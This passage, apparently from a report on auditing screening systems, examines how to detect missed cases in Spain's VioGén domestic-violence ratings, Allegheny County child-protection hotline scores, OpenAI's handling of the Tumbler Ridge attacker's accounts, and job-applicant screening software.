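Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez object when newspapers treat these deaths as failures of prediction. (González Álvarez worked at the Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén.) They point out that the program estimates the risk of another assault, and that killings may have different risk factors. This is a reasonable defence of the questionnaire but a weaker one of the whole system, because police use the rating to decide how much protection a woman gets, and that protection is also supposed to keep her alive.

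Some of the ratings may have been right when police made them. In 26 of the 81 cases, the last rating was more than six months old. But of the women killed after a negligible rating, half died within 75 days of their last assessment, so a review every three months would have come too late for them.

Killings are the best-recorded harm in this field, but the counts still differ. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) gives a government figure of at least 247 women killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. That is far more than the 81 counted in the first ten years would suggest, so the two counts may use different definitions. A judicial review of 98 of the killings found that 55 of the women (56%) had a negligible or low rating, compared with 79% in the earlier study.

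Outside auditors have had less data. The Interior Ministry did not approve a 2018 proposal by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, to examine VioGén from the inside, as BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports. Eticas relied instead on interviews with survivors and on public court data. It found 71 women murdered between 2003 and 2021 who had previously gone to the police, fewer than the 94 that the researchers with ministry data found over a period about half as long.

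Counting only deaths also leaves out nearly all of the misses. According to The Star, VioGén had 92,000 active cases in 2024, and 83% of the women were rated as being at little risk. The Interior Ministry reported that about 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% of those with a low rating had reported further harm. Even at the lower rate, about 6,000 of the roughly 76,000 women rated at little risk would have reported further harm. Not all of these ratings were mistakes, because some women in a group with an 8% risk will come to harm even if the program estimates that risk perfectly. But a study that counted only deaths could not detect a change in the treatment of women who were harmed and survived.

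Those 6,000 include only the women who went back to the police. Santos Hermoso and González Álvarez cite a 2015 survey suggesting that police hear about only 28.5% of cases of partner violence. If women reported repeat violence at that rate, the true rate of repeat violence among those with a negligible rating would be 28% instead of 8%. Women who have reported once may be more likely to report again, or less likely if the first response convinced them that reporting is pointless.

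The harm can also fall on people VioGén did not rate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to forbid her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because police had estimated a low risk, and seven months later the father killed the children. An evaluator who checked the death register only for the mother would miss the children's deaths.

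A good way to find the misses would be to contact a random sample of women with low ratings and ask what has happened since. This would work much better than in telephone triage, because repeat violence is much more common than a missed emergency. If 28% of the women had suffered further violence, 1,000 interviews would measure that share to within about three percentage points. Interviewers would need a safe way to reach the women, since the man may answer the phone or read the messages. Tracking the number of killings from year to year would fail, because there are about six a year among women with low or negligible ratings, and that number could easily double or halve by chance.

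### Child-protection hotlines

When a teacher rings a child-protection hotline about a pupil, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in, which sends a social worker to the home, or to screen it out. The child usually cannot report a wrong decision and may not know that one was made. In some places a model also shows the worker a risk score, calculated from public records about the children and adults involved, but the worker is still the gatekeeper.

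The hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives over 15,000 calls a year. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) analysed 83,311 reports about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014, while the county was still developing its models. Each report included more than 800 pieces of information, including the family's contacts with the prison and welfare systems. For reports that workers screened in, but not for the others, the researchers knew whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years.

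Weighting the investigated cases, as in the Begg–Greenes correction, does not fully solve this. It works only if at least a few reports of every kind are investigated, and call workers may screen out some kinds every time. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore assumed that the workers were right about the kinds they almost always screened out, and added those reports to the data as safe.

In the real data this made no difference to overall performance, because few reports were so clear-cut. In a partly simulated version, workers were always right to dismiss the reports they confidently screened out. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the dismissed ones, but the problem was visible only when the test included them.

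Removal from the home is also a questionable reference standard. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that the call worker is supposed to judge whether a child is at risk, and that many such children need help that does not involve separating the family. A parent's history of drug use may justify a visit even if removal is unlikely. The visit may also make the child safer, just as treatment can change a patient's outcome.

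The same study found that call workers treated some reports as high risk when models predicting a child's removal from home did not. If workers began to defer to such a model, they would stop investigating some of these families. Nobody would then remove the children, so the low scores would look correct in the data.

For reports that workers screen out, one partial outcome evaluators can look for is a re-referral, a later report about the same child. It resembles a recontact, but someone other than the child has to make it, so the result depends on who sees the child. Suppose workers screen out 1,000 reports about two-year-olds and 1,000 about eight-year-olds, and 50 children in each group are being abused. Teachers see the older children every day, so 30 of those 50 get a second report, compared with 10 of the younger ones. Judged by re-referrals, the hotline would seem to miss three times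 as many abused eight-year-olds as two-year-olds, although it missed 50 in each group. If a worker screens out the re-referral too, it adds no new information about whether the child is safe.

The other partial outcome is a hospital visit for an injury. Hospitals record injuries whatever the hotline decided, and a two-year-old with a broken arm is likely to be taken to one. But children also break their arms in playground accidents, so a single visit is weak evidence of abuse. Comparing groups is more informative. If screened-out children with high scores were treated for injuries much more often than screened-out children of the same age with low scores, workers would probably be dismissing reports that deserved investigation. Hospital data help little with neglect or emotional abuse, which may never cause an injury, or with parents who avoid doctors because they fear questions.

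Linking screened-out reports to both kinds of record, separately for each age group, would find many of the physical-abuse cases. A second worker could also reread a random sample without knowing the first decision or the score, which would catch some reports of neglect. Random escalation is harder to justify here than in medicine, because an unnecessary investigation can frighten a whole family, while an unnecessary consultation takes a patient an hour or so.

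Testing the score against removals among investigated families would fail, for the reasons above. Most planted cases would also fail as a test, because the model draws on years of public records and an invented family has none.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge attack

In February 2026, according to Canadian police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months before the attack without telling the police. According to the company, its AI system had not overlooked her.

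O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, set out the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister:

| Step | Who or what carried it out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the account, June 2025 | Automated system | Flagged it |
| Judging whether it broke the rules | Human review | Account banned |
| Judging whether to tell the police | Human review | No referral |
| Noticing that the banned user had another account | Detection system for repeat offenders | Missed it until the attacker's name was public |

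TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff debated whether to contact the police. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) also reports that the company said it had considered a referral but judged that the activity did not meet its threshold.

The software therefore escalated the first account correctly, and the omission that followed was a human decision. The second account was a separate miss and a more typical silent omission, because OpenAI did not know about it until after the attack. An evaluator who attributed both omissions to the AI, or both to the staff, would be wrong about one of them.

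Whether the June decision was undertriage depends on the reference standard. O'Leary writes that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning, which the rules then required, so the decision may have been correct under that protocol. Judged by the later attack, it was a terrible miss. OpenAI has since relaxed the criteria, no longer requiring that a user have discussed a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary states that the company would refer the same account today. This suggests that the rule was more at fault than the people applying it, although it is easier to be sure of that in hindsight.

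OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community for not alerting the police, DW reported. In September 2026, British Columbia sued the company over the same failure, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a limited number of cases are investigated further. The company notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. This process can miss a dangerous user at any stage, so an audit would have to sample unflagged conversations, flagged ones that staff dismissed, and accounts that staff banned without a referral, as happened with the first Tumbler Ridge account.

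So far OpenAI has published a figure only for the cases it escalated, which was over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many conversations it had examined, how many referrals led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The referrals could cover nearly all of the dangerous users or a small fraction of them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not listed the measures it will contain.

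Even the referrals that are made are hard to judge. In medicine, a clinician who sees an escalated patient can usually find out what was wrong. Rijo describes a case that OpenAI cited as a success, in which Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He was held for 54 days and released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If the farmer never attacks anyone, the referral may have prevented a murder, or it may have led to the jailing of a man who would have done nothing.

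A random audit is a poor way to find future attackers. Suppose staff review 100,000 flagged accounts in a year without referring them to the police, and five of the users later attack someone. An audit of 2,000 of those accounts would have about a 10% chance of including any of the five, and even then the auditor might well agree with the first reviewer. The audit could still show how often two reviewers disagree about the same conversation, which matters when one reviewer decides whether to tell the police.

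Working backwards from the harm is more promising. After each serious attack, investigators could ask AI companies to search for the attacker's accounts and report what their systems and staff had decided about them. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account in roughly this way after the name became public. If companies did this for every such attack, including those where nobody suspected a chatbot was involved, they would learn at which stage they tend to miss dangerous users. The search would not find people who had used a false name, and it would not show how many harmless users had written similar things. Companies would need that number before lowering a threshold, since many people write about violence in fiction or in anger.

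OpenAI could also apply its new criteria to the other accounts it banned for violence under the old ones. In the letter, O'Leary promises further work on the criteria and detection thresholds but does not mention such a review.

Waiting for people to come back would not reveal these omissions. Banned users can appeal, which may correct a needless ban, but no user appeals against a decision not to call the police. Users who return under a new account are trying not to be recognised, and their intended victims do not know that anyone has made a decision about them.

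### Job applicants

Screening software for job applications usually passes a small share to a recruiter and rejects the rest. When it wrongly rejects an applicant, the employer loses work that the person would have done well, but has no performance to record because the person never did the job. The applicant may do well at another company, but that is a different job with different colleagues, and the first employer seldom hears of it.

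Suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs and the software forwards 500 to recruiters. The recruiters interview all 500, find 200 suitable and hire the best 100. A year later, 90 of them are doing well. The employer would have seen the same results whether the software had rejected no suitable applicants or 2,000, but may still conclude from them that the software works.

To find out, the employer could interview a random 1% of the 9,500 rejected applicants without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. If 19 of these 95 people proved suitable, an estimated 1,900 of all the rejected applicants would be suitable. The software would then have found 200 of about 2,100 suitable applicants, a sensitivity of under 10%, while picking the same number of applicants at random would have found about 105.

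An interview gives only a panel's opinion, and recruiters may share the software's biases, especially if its developers trained it on the recruiters' past decisions. The stricter test is to hire some applicants the software rejected and see how they do. A large employer that hires for the same job every month could learn a good deal this way in a few years, but hiring five of the 19 in the example would show very little.

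The employer also has little reason to look for suitable applicants the software rejected. It needed 100 people and had 200 suitable ones to choose from, so at most it missed somewhat better candidates among the other 1,900. A triage service that misses a heart attack may face an inquest, but here nearly all of the loss falls on the applicants, who cannot tell a wrong rejection from a right one. With only 100 jobs, most suitable applicants would have been disappointed anyway, so the more serious complaint is that the software may keep rejecting the same people for a bad reason. If many employers buy the same product, a person it underrates may be rejected by all of them.

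Outsiders can test whether the software rejects applicants for bad reasons, even without knowing any outcomes. They can send in pairs of invented applications that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's name, age or whether they have a two-year gap in employment. If the software forwards 60 of 500 applications without the gap and 30 of 500 with it, the gap has halved the chance of being forwarded. The Dutch calls about the vomiting boy used the same design, which is easier to carry out here because an application is only a document. As with planted patients, testers should withdraw any application that succeeds.

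An auditor with access to the employer's files can also compare how often the software rejects men and women, or older and younger applicants. A large difference justifies a closer look, but it does not identify the suitable people who were turned away. Equal rates do not prove that there were none, because the software could reject the best candidates in every group equally often.

Outcome linkage, the most informative method in medicine, fails for hiring software because rejected applicants have no later record to link to. Performance reviews cover only people who were hired, and an applicant who reapplies with the same CV will probably get the same score. Interviewing applicants at random is therefore the best way to estimate how many suitable people the software rejects, and paired applications can show why it rejects some of them.
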